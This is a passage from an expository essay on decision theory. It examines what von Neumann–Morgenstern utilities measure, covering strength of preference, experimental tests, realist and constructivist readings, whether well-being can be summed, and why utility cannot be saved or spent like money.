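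Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa collected the resulting mistakes in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). The most important is to say that a person prefers A to B *because* A has the higher utility. This reverses the order of the construction, since the contractor's preferences came first and the analyst derived the 0.8 from them. The analyst can still use the number to predict how he will rank a new lottery, just as a map made by walking the streets can help someone find a new route. (Whether some quantity in the agent's mind also produces the preferences is a separate question, and the theorem does not answer it.)

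A person's utilities already reflect his attitude to risk, so risk gives him no further reason to choose between gambles with equal expected utility. The contractor's $10,000 profit has a utility of 0.5, and so does an even chance of W or B. Advising him to take the sure profit because the gamble's utilities are more spread out would count his dislike of risk twice.

Luce and Raiffa also rejected the inference from a larger difference in utility to a stronger desire for the change. The contractor's utility rises by 0.5 when a $10,000 loss becomes a $10,000 profit, and by only 0.2 when a profit of $50,000 becomes one of $100,000. It does not follow that he wants the first improvement more strongly. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, and none of them mentions a preference for one *change* over another. (They gave a similar warning about comparing one person's utilities with another's.)

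### Strength of preference

But we could ask the contractor directly which improvement he wants more. Pareto considered such questions in his *Manual* and dismissed them as too imprecise for science. The economist Oskar Lange revived the idea in 1934, and the mathematician Franz Alt gave it a sound theory two years later. Baccelli and Mongin explain that Alt started from a ranking of *pairs* of options. The agent judges whether moving from x to w is a bigger improvement than moving from z to y. Under suitable axioms, these judgments yield a function v whose differences rank the improvements, and v is also unique up to a positive affine transformation.

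Judgments about improvements determine one function, v, and choices between gambles determine another, u. Both assign numbers to the same outcomes, each on its own interval scale, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, but the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes may differ.

In *Relative Risk Aversion* (working paper 1981, final version 1982), Dyer and Sarin separate strength of preference from attitude to risk. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble averages four oranges, so by the usual definition this person is risk averse. If u(0) = 0 and u(8) = 1, this indifference implies u(3) = 0.5.

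But suppose this person also feels that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight. Then v(3) is also 0.5, and the value they place on the gamble reflects only how quickly they tire of oranges, not any separate attitude toward risk. Dyer and Sarin call such a person *relatively risk neutral*.

Two other people might make the same choice but enjoy oranges differently. One enjoys every orange equally, so for him four oranges are halfway between none and eight. He would still accept three instead of the gamble, giving up an orange to avoid the risk, so he is *relatively risk averse*. The other gets half as much enjoyment from two oranges as from eight, yet will not give up the gamble for fewer than three. She is *relatively risk prone*, although the usual definition also classes her as risk averse. All three people have the same VNM utilities for zero,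 three and eight oranges, so an observer who saw only these choices could not tell them apart.

The same method can divide a person's caution into two parts. Suppose Bernoulli's man has 100 ducats and stakes 50 of them at even odds, so he is equally likely to end up with 50 or 150. His choices between gambles follow the logarithm, but his judgments of how much better one sum is than another follow the square root, as Cramer had suggested. He then judges the step from 50 ducats to about 93.3 to be as large an improvement as the step from 93.3 to 150, because the square root of 93.3 is midway between √50 and √150. When he chooses, however, he finds the gamble as good as about 86.6 ducats for certain, which is 13.4 less than its average of 100. Half of that difference comes from the declining value of money to him (100 to 93.3), and half from his attitude to risk (93.3 to 86.6).

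Dyer and Sarin express this division with a second measure, m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), which describes how quickly additional amounts lose value to the person. The person is relatively risk averse where r(x) is greater than m(x). For Bernoulli's man, r is 1/100 and m is 1/200. They also suggest that a wavy utility curve, like those researchers had found among business managers, might come from a wavy v and a constant attitude to risk. In that case, the managers would value gains and losses unevenly but treat risk the same way whatever the stakes.

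All of this depends on measuring v, which Dyer and Sarin acknowledge is hard. Asking about gambles assumes that u and v are the same, which is the point in dispute. Asking how much money someone would pay for each improvement brings in a second good, and the answers measure strength of preference only if the value of the money doesn't depend on what else the person has. The remaining method is introspection, which observed choices can't check. The economist R. G. D. Allen had made this objection to Lange in 1935. It is decisive for a strict ordinalist, but for anyone else it is a reason to treat the answers carefully and check them against other evidence.

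### The case for a link

John Harsanyi, an economist who used VNM utility to defend utilitarianism, argued that preferences between lotteries *should* depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. If he was right, u and v differ only in their zero and unit, and the third inference that Luce and Raiffa rejected is valid. Ellsberg and Fishburn disagreed because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk.

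Rakesh Sarin identified what would close the gap. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, he shows that VNM utility measures strength of preference if, among other conditions, the size of an improvement in one state of the world does not depend on what the person would get in the other states. A coin toss shows how such a condition works. Suppose someone judges coffee to be exactly halfway between milk and tea, and holds a gamble that brings coffee on heads and milk on tails. We offer to improve it in one of two ways:

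- Replace the coffee on heads with tea, which produces an even chance of tea or milk.
- Replace the milk on tails with coffee, which produces coffee for certain.

This person judges the two replacements to be equally big improvements, and heads and tails are equally likely. If the size of each improvement doesn't depend on what the other side of the coin brings, the two resulting prospects must be equally good. The person is indifferent between coffee and an even chance of tea or milk, so u also puts coffee halfway between tea and milk.

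A cautious person could reply that replacing the milk on tails removes the only bad result, which may matter more when heads already brings something decent. The independence axiom does not rule this out, because it requires only that a shared outcome leave the *order* of two lotteries unchanged. Sarin's condition requires that a shared outcome leave the *size* of an improvement unchanged. Dyer and Sarin point out that neither the VNM axioms nor Savage's guarantee this. As a compromise, the decision theorists David Bell and Howard Raiffa proposed that a rational person should have the same relative attitude to risk at every level of v. Then u need not equal v, but v and a single number for the person's caution determine u.

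In *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) tested whether people's two functions agree. They recruited 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan, near Paris, interviewed each one individually at a computer, and excluded three whose answers were erratic.

To measure utility from risky choices, the experimenters started with a gamble that paid 5,000 French francs (about $830) with a one-in-three chance and 2,000 otherwise. They lowered the 2,000 to 1,000 and found how far the 5,000 had to rise before a student was indifferent between the two gambles. If it had to rise to 8,000, that increase exactly made up for losing 1,000 francs in the other two-thirds of cases. They then replaced the 5,000 with 8,000 and repeated the question until they had measured six increases. Each increase made up for the same loss at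 the same odds, so all six are equal in utility.

The direct judgments involved no probabilities. The students named an amount that felt as large an improvement over their first answer as that answer felt over 5,000 francs, and continued upwards in the same way. The table gives the average answers in francs.

| Equal steps above 5,000 | From risky choices | From direct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (carried over) |
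| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The differences between the columns were not statistically significant at any step (p-values between 0.118 and 0.211). In both columns, the steps generally get larger in francs as the amounts rise. On average, then, the students judged that additional money mattered less as the amounts rose, as Bernoulli had supposed. Risky choices alone could not have shown this.

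To check whether the students had used the same rule of thumb for both sets of questions, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of them what sure amounts they found as good as various gambles. The results fitted the other two methods when the better prize had a one-in-three chance, but not when it had a two-in-three chance. In one gamble, the students had a two-thirds chance of winning their sixth amount and a one-third chance of winning 5,000 francs. On average, they found this as good as 13,329 francs for certain. Expected utility predicts a sure amount four of the six steps up the scale, or around 18,000 francs, so the students were much more cautious than their other answers implied.

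No single VNM utility function fits answers like these. Abdellaoui and colleagues explained them with *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. In this theory, people give each probability a weight that may differ from the probability itself. Earlier studies had found that people give a one-in-three chance a weight of about one third, but a two-in-three chance a weight of about 0.51. When Abdellaoui and colleagues corrected for these weights, all four measurements agreed.

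This result supports a link between risky choice and strength of preference, but it makes it harder to read *VNM* utilities as strengths, because the utility that matched the direct judgments had been corrected for probability weighting. An analyst who used the two-in-three gambles and assumed expected utility, as the contractor's analyst did, would have mistaken the students' treatment of probabilities for a steep decline in the value of money. An agent who satisfies the axioms needs no such correction, so one might guess that the agent's two functions would agree. The experiment can't confirm that guess, because its participants didn't satisfy the axioms.

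The evidence for agreement is also weaker than it looks from the matching curves. The students made only hypothetical choices, for a flat fee of 150 francs. A study of 47 people can easily miss a moderate difference, and all five of the averages that could differ were higher for the direct judgments, by about 12 per cent at the top. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students may have given too much importance to the two amounts that served as the reference step. They found nothing significant at the level of individuals, so the result concerns group averages. The probability weights came from other studies of other people. However, a 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder had found similar agreement for health, using the proportion of time a person suffers from migraine.

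Abdellaoui and colleagues hoped that further work might lead to one index of utility for many kinds of decision, but a later experiment went against this. *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) compared choices between gambles with choices between earlier and later payments, first with 68 students in Rotterdam and then with a second group in Paris. For gains, utility was concave when measured from gambles but straight when measured from delayed payments. The two measures were also uncorrelated, so a student whose utility curved sharply in one setting was no more likely to have sharply curved utility in the other. The experiment included no direct judgments of strength of preference, so it does not contradict the 2007 result. But if strength of preference shaped both kinds of choice, one would expect some correlation.

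### Happiness and welfare

Even strength of preference concerns what someone wants, not how the outcome feels when it arrives. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call the quantity that economists infer from choices *decision utility* and contrast it with *experienced utility*, the pleasure or pain a person feels during an experience. They propose to measure experienced utility moment by moment, without gambles, and to build the total for a whole episode from those measurements. Kahneman had argued three years earlier that such measurements are useful to economists where people's choices are inconsistent and therefore a poor guide to what they want.

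Decision utility and experienced utility can differ because people forecast their feelings badly, but they can also differ when the forecast is right. For example, a doctor might want to leave a pleasant suburban practice for a remote clinic whose patients have no other doctor, even though she knows she would be lonely and tired there and happier if she stayed. Suppose she would rather resign and accept a 60% chance of getting the post and a 40% chance of having no job than stay where she is. If no job has a utility of 0 and the clinic a utility of 1, her practice has a utility below 0.6. A function that measured her happiness would rank the practice above the clinic, so it could not be her VNM utility function.

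She is worse off at the clinic if welfare consists in happiness, but better off if it consists in getting what one wants. Her utilities are consistent with both views, because outcomes in the theorem can include anything the agent cares about, including other people's health. Even if her preferences always followed her welfare, the numbers might still not measure it. Her preferences would then rank outcomes by how good they are for her, but the differences in utility would also reflect how willing she is to take risks with her own good, just as the difference between three oranges and eight reflected more than a taste for oranges.

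The doctor thinks she is knowingly sacrificing her own good for someone else's, and nothing in her choices between gambles shows that she is wrong. If whatever a person prefers were better for them by definition, VNM utility would measure welfare, at least for ranking outcomes, but nobody could knowingly make such a sacrifice.

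## Whether utility explains preferences or only records them

The analyst used only the contractor's preferences to derive his utility of 0.8 for a $50,000 profit. But perhaps the contractor also wants the profit to some definite degree, and this led him to choose as he did. Philosophers disagree about whether his utility function measures any such strength of desire.

*Constructivists* hold that preferences are fundamental and that a utility function only describes the pattern in them. On this view, utility cannot be the reason for a preference, just as a batsman's average cannot be the reason he scores runs. *Realists* hold that utility measures something that exists independently of preferences, and that preferences are evidence of it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott, 2026) draws this distinction for degrees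 of belief, but it carries over to utility.

The philosopher Patrick Maher took the constructivist side in 1993, when he called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". This view is attractive mainly because it requires so few assumptions. Even a sceptic who doubts that desires come in amounts can give utility an exact meaning, because the theorem defines it in terms of preferences, which are easier to observe.

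Many realists think utility measures how strongly a person desires an outcome. They can point out that we ordinarily explain what people do by what they believe and want, and that an explanation needs something distinct from the behaviour it explains. Broome thinks utility measures goodness instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, he takes a higher utility to mean that an outcome is objectively better, and suggests that one thing is better than another just in case a rational person would prefer it. He also argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so anyone whose preferences are judgments of betterness must accept that axiom. (This is a view about what the numbers measure. It does not conflict with his advice against using the *word* "utility" for a person's good.)

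A separate dispute concerns what preferences are. Many economists identify them with choices, or with dispositions to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. One can agree with them and still be a constructivist about utility. The contractor's judgment that D is better than a gamble would then be a real state of his mind, while the 0.5 would only be a number the analyst uses to record his preferences.

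Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right interpretation of utilities depends on what the theory is for. He thinks it is better to treat them as psychologically real when describing how people choose, but that normative decision theory needs the interpretation that they merely represent preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides more with the economists. She argues that even someone who wants to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in decision-theoretic models behaviourally.

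### Being representable as a maximizer

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot show what an agent believes and desires, or that the agent ought to maximize expected utility. They have in mind theorems like Savage's, which derive probabilities as well as utilities, but what they say about utility also applies to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If they are right, that theorem does not establish realism, though it may seem to favour it by recovering a definite utility function from an agent's preferences.

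They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller who never tires, but it isn't one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, so his preferences satisfy the axioms. A blow to the head then gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, yet he prefers the course of action that will keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him the same utilities, because his preferences are the same, but those utilities no longer describe what he wants.

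One might object that desires and preferences are too closely connected for anyone to be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds an assumption about minds that is not part of the theorem. They argue that any assumption strong enough to rule out such a state is either unsupported or uninteresting.

Suppose first that people in fact have the utilities that the theorem assigns to them. Then they must satisfy the axioms, and experiments show that they often do not. Everyday choices also look inconsistent. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A realist could reply that the theorem's utilities are approximately right, but rival theories such as prospect theory predict choices more accurately. Or the realist could say only that people would have these utilities if they satisfied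 the axioms. But nobody has evidence about such people, and they might satisfy the axioms by following some quite different rule.

We could instead make the claim true by definition, using "utility" to mean the number that the theorem assigns. But then people who break the axioms have no utilities, though they plainly have desires. The theory could still cover the shopper if she takes great pleasure in a large percentage discount, and she may. If utility must include every impulse and bias, however, it becomes whatever remains of preference after we have allowed for belief, and it is no surprise that people maximize it.

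The argument from experiments damages realism about *VNM* utility more than realism in general. Prospect theory also has a utility function, and in the French experiment it was the utilities corrected for probability weighting that matched the students' direct judgments. People may well have degrees of desire that an analyst could measure with a better theory of how they choose.

Meacham and Weisberg find the same gap in a popular argument for maximizing expected utility. The argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as a maximizer, and that we therefore ought to be maximizers. Suppose that drinking a glass of old malt whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, given what he actually wants, but he prefers to pour it down the sink and does so. He has still broken none of the axioms if his preferences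 as a whole match those of some possible maximizer with puritanical tastes.

To condemn Jones, we must also assume that the utilities the theorem assigns him are his real ones, which raises the same difficulties as before. We could conclude only that people ought to choose *as if* they were maximizing expected utility, but that only means they ought to satisfy the axioms, which we assumed at the start. This criticism slightly understates the theorem's value, because it is a real discovery that accepting four modest-looking conditions commits a person to averaging. But the justification still has to come from the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg would prefer to defend the rule as philosophers defend principles in ethics, by weighing its advantages and testing it against particular cases.

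### The same preferences under another rule

Other numbers can represent the same preferences if the rule for scoring lotteries changes with them, as with the geometric mean in the example of tea, coffee and milk. For the contractor, such a change can also reverse what we would conclude about what he wants.

Replace each of his utilities u with the exponential w = 100ᵘ:

| Outcome | u | w = 100ᵘ |
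|---|---|---|
| W: loss of $10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| D: profit of $10,000 | 0.5 | 10 |
| C: profit of $50,000 | 0.8 | 39.8 |
| B: profit of $100,000 | 1 | 100 |

The new rule for scoring a lottery is to take the logarithm of each w, to base 100, and then average. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so

Σ L(x) log₁₀₀ w(x) = Σ L(x)u(x),

and every lottery gets the same score as before. A 60% chance of C, and otherwise W, still scores 0.48 and loses to D, which scores 0.5. Without the logarithms it would win easily, because the plain average of its w-values is 24.3 and D's is 10.

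If we read the two columns as degrees of desire, they describe very different men. The man described by u values each extra dollar less as he gets richer, and he chooses by simple averaging. The man described by w values each extra dollar more as he gets richer: an extra $10,000 adds 4.5 between W and D, about 7.5 between D and C, and about 12 between C and B. But he follows a cautious rule that offsets this. The two men have the same preferences over every lottery, so we can't tell from the contractor's choices between gambles which of them he is.

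Any strictly increasing function can replace the exponential in transforming the utilities, provided the new rule reverses the transformation before averaging. Elliott describes the same method for degrees of belief, building on an example that the philosopher Lyle Zynda published in 2000. Each probability p becomes 9p + 1, so impossibility counts as 1 and certainty as 10. The new rule multiplies each outcome's utility by this number, subtracts the utility once, and adds the results. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, every option scores nine times its expected utility, and the ranking stays the same.

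For a constructivist, all of these describe the same preferences, and there is nothing else for them to get right. They look like a problem for the realist, who seems to need a reason to believe in u rather than w.

Elliott, a realist, replies that two representations can look different and still describe the same thing. Rods of 2 and 3 metres, laid end to end, measure 5 metres. We could instead label each rod with 10 raised to the power of its length. The two rods would then be 100 and 1,000, the combined rod would be 100,000, and we would multiply where we now add. Physical laws would look different too. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is a constant k times the extension. If we relabelled force in the same way, its label would be the extension's label raised to the power k. Nobody would conclude from this that length is unreal, or that we must find out whether rods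 "really" add or multiply.

In the same way, u with averaging and w with logarithms can be two notations for one state of mind. Elliott calls this view *structural realism*. Roughly, two theories are equivalent if each quantity in one can be converted, value by value, into a matching quantity in the other, and the matching quantities always determine the same preferences.

I think of the reply as successful against the mere existence of w, but it does not make the two men identical.

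Someone who claims that steps in w measure how much the contractor wants each improvement is making a rival claim about his mind, in which the logarithm is a separate attitude to risk. Elliott treats theories that add such an attitude as describing a different psychology, even where the preferences agree. To decide between the two claims, we would need other evidence, such as the contractor's direct judgments about which improvements are larger. Elliott accepts that preferences are not enough, and argues in an earlier paper, *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, that choices leave beliefs and desires radically underdetermined.

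### What "maximize your utility" tells an agent

On the constructivist reading, advice to maximize utility is only advice to be consistent with the preferences the agent already holds. Fishburn's analyst recommended a bid of about $206,000, which follows from the contractor's answers about tickets, his chances of winning at each price, and the axioms. If the contractor hears this and still prefers to bid $220,000, his preferences conflict. He can remove the conflict by lowering the bid or by revising what he said about the tickets, and the theory gives no reason to choose one over the other.

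Such advice can still help someone who is sure about simple gambles but unsure about a complicated one. It helps less if preferences are just choices, because the contractor will then prefer whichever bid he makes. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* accordingly allows that an agent can use this version of the theory to guide his actions, but only to a certain extent. Telling the contractor that he ought to *have* a utility function doesn't help either, because, as Meacham and Weisberg observe, every option maximizes expected utility for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

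A realist can criticize even consistent preferences. If utility is degree of desire, Jones should drink the whisky because his preferences do not fit what he wants, however consistent they are. If utility is goodness, a contractor who consistently preferred large losses could be wrong about what is worth having.

But the realist then has to explain why anyone should maximize *average* utility. The constructivist avoids this question because the contractor's utilities already reflect his caution. If utility is a degree of desire that we could in principle measure without gambles, a cautious person can ask why a bad result should not get more weight than its probability. Sarin's condition, that the size of an improvement does not depend on what would happen otherwise, would answer this, but a cautious person has grounds to reject it.

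### Magnitudes that may not add

Suppose the realist is right that the contractor's degrees of desire for outcomes cause his preferences. It still does not follow that two of these degrees can be added to make a larger one. Temperature is real and has effects, but combining two objects does not add their temperatures. A realist who thinks utility is an extensive quantity, like mass, needs a separate argument for that claim.

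The philosopher Jacob Nebel has examined what such an argument would require for well-being. In *Utils and Shmutils* (2021), he proposes that theories of social welfare should deal in quantities with a unit, such as "2 utils", rather than bare numbers such as 2. This makes it possible to distinguish a real change in someone's well-being from a mere change in the unit of measurement. But a unit does not by itself tell us what it would mean to put two amounts together. (Degrees Celsius are units too.)

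Philosophers often write as if well-being could be summed. Derek Parfit, for example, compared the total in a large population to the mass of milk in a heap of bottles that each hold one drop. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) objects that an interval scale does not justify such talk. If two systems are each at 2 °C, adding the numbers gives the sum of their *differences* from the freezing point of water, not a sum of temperatures. Calling some level of well-being zero does not help unless there is reason to think that a life at that level contains no well-being.

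To make sense of sums, Nebel looks for a way of combining things that behaves like laying rods end to end. Write a ∘ b for the rod made by joining a and b. Length is extensive because rods satisfy five conditions:

- "At least as long as" is transitive.
- Any two rods are comparable in length.
- It makes no difference to the total length how we group the rods as we join them.
- Joining the same rod to each of two others does not change which is longer.
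- No rod is infinitely longer than another.

These conditions hold exactly when we can assign each rod a number ℓ such that longer rods get higher numbers and

ℓ(a ∘ b) = ℓ(a) + ℓ(b).

The numbers are then unique except for the unit, so the scale has a natural zero.

The VNM theorem also has a way of combining things, but mixing lotteries averages their utilities instead of adding them, so we can't use it to work out what a sum of utilities would be. Joining a rod to a copy of itself doubles the length, whereas an even chance of C or C is just C, and its utility is still 0.8.

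A realist about desire could look for another operation, such as having two things together. But someone with no shoes may desire a left shoe and a right shoe equally. Adding a left shoe to each gives two left shoes in one case and a pair in the other. This breaks the fourth condition, so these desires do not add as lengths do.

For well-being, Nebel considers joining stretches of a single life, joining whole lives side by side or one after another, and using the word "and" to join facts that are good for a person. He finds that each proposal depends on highly controversial claims about what is good. Only some theories of well-being can accept those claims, and Nebel is unsure whether they are worth accepting. He therefore leaves open whether sums of well-being exist, but denies that philosophers can take them for granted.

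## Why utility cannot be saved up or spent

Even if the answer to Nebel's question were that amounts of well-being add up, it would not follow that well-being can be saved or spent. Lengths add up, but nobody can remove a rod's length and save it for later. Yet people who know the VNM theorem well still talk about gaining, losing and spending utility as if it were money.

### What makes money a resource

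VNM utility is a label on a complete outcome, so it lacks four features that money has. A woman with $100 in her purse has a definite amount of money at a definite time. If she finds another $20, the two sums make $120. She can put some of it in a drawer tonight and take it out tomorrow. She can also exchange it for a meal, after which the restaurant has the money and she doesn't.

Fishburn's contractor assigns a utility of 0.8 to a $50,000 profit before he has bid for the job, and he would assign the same number if he never bid. He also assigns utilities to a $10,000 loss and a $100,000 profit, though at most one of these outcomes will happen. The 0.8 is therefore not an amount of something he has.

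The closest thing an agent has to a stock of utility is the expected utility of his present prospects, which can change from day to day. Suppose that on Monday the contractor has a 60% chance of the $50,000 profit and will otherwise lose $10,000, which gives him an expected utility of 0.48. On Tuesday he learns that he will certainly lose the $10,000, and his expected utility drops to 0. It drops only because his information has changed. He has not spent the 0.48, and nobody else has gained it.

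A person cannot add two utilities together, because the outcomes they label exclude each other. *Terminology suggestion*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, partly blames the confusion on the word "utils", which sounds like a quantity of stuff. The post recommends "degrees utility" as a reminder that we can average utilities, like temperatures in Celsius, but not add them.

One reader objected that the formula for expected utility does add utilities. The author replied that it adds them only after multiplying each by a probability, and that the probabilities sum to one. More generally, a weighted sum of utilities is itself a utility if the weights sum to one, even when they could not be probabilities. If x and y are the utilities of two outcomes, the sum 2x − y passes this test, because

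2(ax + b) − (ay + b) = a(2x − y) + b.

It is the utility that an outcome would need in order for x to lie exactly halfway between it and y. (Another reader complained that "degrees" wrongly suggests that we can compare one person's utility with another's, as we can compare the temperatures of two rooms. The author answered that "utils" has the same fault.)

*Differences* between utilities do add, once we have fixed the unit. For the contractor, going from a $10,000 profit to $50,000 is a gain of 0.3 in utility, and going from $50,000 to $100,000 is a gain of 0.2, so going straight from $10,000 to $100,000 is a gain of 0.5. This may be why utility is easy to mistake for a substance. But each gain is between two particular outcomes, and the same event may bring a different gain from a different starting point.

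Utility cannot be saved up because it does not belong to a particular time. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's own version of the theory, every outcome occurs at one standard moment, so there is no later date to save for. If we instead let outcomes extend over time, each outcome is a whole history, and the agent has a single utility number for that entire history.

As for exchange, when the contractor pays a bricklayer, dollars pass between them, but the contractor's ranking of outcomes stays with him. (Game theorists sometimes assume that players can pay each other in utility, but the players need money, or something like it, to make the payment.)

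### Values that belong to whole outcomes

Another LessWrong essay, *Pinpointing Utility*, calls utilities "monolithic". Each utility belongs to a whole outcome, so we cannot take the value of one part and attach it to a different outcome. The essay's main example is a wizard who turns a person into a whale for a day.

To give the whale day a number, we need to choose a zero and a unit. Let a normal day have a utility of 0 and a normal day with a tasty sandwich a utility of 1. If the whale day has a utility of 500, the person is indifferent between the sandwich for certain and a 1/500 chance of being a whale. Suppose they are also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. A sunny day then has a utility of 1/0.3, or 3⅓, so it is as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale. This comparison follows from the axioms and the two earlier answers, so we don't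 need to ask the person about it directly.

A day with two sandwiches does not have to have a utility of 2, which would make it as good as a 1/250 chance of being a whale. The unit was the difference that one sandwich makes to a day without any, and a second might add less or make the person ill. A day with a sandwich and a 30% chance of sun does not have to have a utility of 2 either. *Pinpointing Utility* imagines someone who learned as a child that "bread in the sun" is very bad. This person might enjoy a sandwich on a rainy day and enjoy a sunny day without one, but be horrified by the two together. Similarly, the utility of the whale day can't simply be added to that of another outcome, which might have no oceans for the whale to swim in.

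A $20 note adds $20 to any purse, but we can be sure a sandwich adds one unit of utility only on the kind of day on which we measured it. *VNM expected utility theory*, a third essay from the same forum, warns that VNM utility measures the value of outcomes, not items. "The utility of a sandwich" is short for the difference in utility between two outcomes, so it has no definite size until we specify them.

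Sometimes a part does make the same difference wherever it appears, and there is a way to check. Offer the person a choice between two gambles:

- An even chance of a sunny day with a sandwich or a normal day without one.
- An even chance of a sunny day without a sandwich or a rainy day with one.

Each gamble gives a 50% chance of sun and a 50% chance of a sandwich. They differ only in whether the sun and the sandwich come on the same day. Someone who hates eating sandwiches in the sun will choose the second gamble. Someone who is indifferent between the gambles must give a sunny day with a sandwich a utility of 4⅓, the sum of 3⅓ and 1, so the sandwich adds as much utility to a sunny day as to a rainy one.

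*Pinpointing Utility* calls this the independence of marginal utilities. It is easy to confuse with the independence axiom, which concerns prizes that never come together, while the sun and the sandwich can. None of the four axioms implies it, and it usually holds only within limits. How much a sandwich adds will depend on whether the person is hungry, for instance. (A similar condition decides whether we may add up utilities over the days or years of a life.)

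The essay also warns against treating a utility as something the person *experiences*. If we put the zero at the whale day instead, a normal day scores −500, but ordinary life is no worse than before. The essay calls it a "type error" to object that this score makes ordinary life a torment. Programmers use that term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of data. A compiler will often catch such an error, but nothing alerts a person who makes one when reasoning about utilities.

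### Saving money for a second day

A person who puts money aside for tomorrow may seem to be saving utility. Suppose that the woman's $100 has to last for two days, and that anything left over at the end is worthless to her. If she spends c₁ dollars on the first day and c₂ on the second, her utility for the two days is

u = √(c₁ × c₂).

| Spent on day one | Spent on day two | Utility |
|---|---|---|
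| $100 | $0 | 0 |
| $90 | $10 | 30 |
| $80 | $20 | 40 |
| $50 | $50 | 50 |
| $20 | $80 | 40 |

The second plan has a utility of 30, so it is as good to her as a gamble with a 60% chance of the even split and a 40% chance of the first plan, which leaves her nothing for day two.

She prefers the even split, so she spends $50 on the first day and puts $50 in a drawer. She has saved money. To save utility as well, she would need to have had some on the first day and kept it for the second, but the score belongs to the two days together, not to the first day alone. If she spends the other $50 on the second day, the two days score 50. If a thief empties the drawer overnight, they score 0, even though her first day was the same.

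We can't divide the 50 between the two days either. Suppose the first day had a utility of its own, f(c₁), and the second day had a utility g(c₂), and the two summed to u. If she spends nothing on the second day, u is 0 however much she spends on the first. So f(c₁) + g(0) = 0 for every value of c₁, which means that f never changes. By the same argument, g never changes. Their sum would then be the same for every plan, but u ranges from 0 to 50. (The logarithm of u does split into a sum, ½ log c₁ + ½ log c₂, and it ranks sure plans in the same order as long as she spends something on each day. But taking logarithms is not a positive affine transformation, so the new function belongs to someone who gambles differently.)

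Unlike utility, her money can earn interest. If a bank pays 10% overnight, she can deposit $50 and take out $55, which raises her utility from 50 to √(50 × 55), or about 52.4, an increase of about 5%. But if we had added 100 to all her utilities, which would leave her preferences unchanged, the same deposit would have raised her utility from 150 to about 152.4, or by less than 2%. Her utility therefore has no definite rate of interest.

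She saves because money spent on one day does her no good if she has none to spend on the other, not because she is averse to risking the whole sum. If she splits her money evenly between the two days, her utility is half of the total, whatever the total is. She would therefore be indifferent between $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing, provided she learned the result before the first day.

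### What "buying utility" can mean

Economists often talk as if people bought utility, which is harmless as shorthand. Macmillan's *10.3 Spending the Marginal Dollar*, part of an economics textbook, defines the *marginal utility per dollar* spent on a good as the additional utility from spending one more dollar on it. In the textbook's example, a consumer called Sammy has to divide his income between wings and potatoes, and he asks whether he would be better off spending a little more on one and a little less on the other.

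The woman with $100 can use the same method. If she plans to spend $90 on the first day and $10 on the second, moving one dollar to the second day raises her utility from 30 to √(89 × 11), or about 31.3. She should keep moving dollars until another move would no longer raise her utility, which happens at the even split. Moving one more dollar would lower her utility from 50 to about 49.99.

Under the $90–$10 plan, a small extra amount of money adds 1.5 units of utility per dollar if she spends it on the second day and 1/6 of a unit per dollar if she spends it on the first. Changing the unit of utility changes both rates but not their ratio, so on every acceptable scale the extra money adds nine times as much utility on the second day as on the first.

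The shorthand also works when there is risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a thief will take whatever she leaves in the drawer overnight. An even split is still her best plan, but its expected utility is only 0.8 × 50, or 40. A $2 lock would make the drawer safe, leaving her $49 for each day and a utility of 49. She might say that the lock bought her 9 units of utility for $2, or 4.5 per dollar. This is shorthand for saying that she bought a lock, which raised her expected utility by 9, an average of 4.5 for each dollar she spent on it.

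These figures hold only for the situation in which she buys the lock. If one lock is enough, a second would cost another $2 and add nothing. This matters for people who try to simplify their spending by estimating how much expected utility a dollar brings elsewhere and buying only things that beat that rate. The method saves them from comparing every possible purchase with every other, and it works well if each purchase is small and does not affect the value of the rest. But if someone with no shoes judged a left shoe and a right shoe separately, each would look like a waste of money, even if the pair were worth buying.

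### Sacrificing one's own utility

*VNM expected utility theory* argues that an agent who satisfies the axioms cannot give up utility for others the way a generous person could give up a resource, because "such a sacrifice is a contradiction".

Suppose the woman's brother has lost his wallet, and she can either keep her $100 while he goes hungry or give it to him and go hungry herself. After considering how hungry each of them would be and how much she cares about him, she prefers to give him the money. The outcome in which he eats therefore has the higher utility for her, and she chooses it. To sacrifice utility for his sake, she would have to give him the money while preferring, all things considered, to keep it. Her concern for him cannot be a reason to do that, because her preference already takes it into account.

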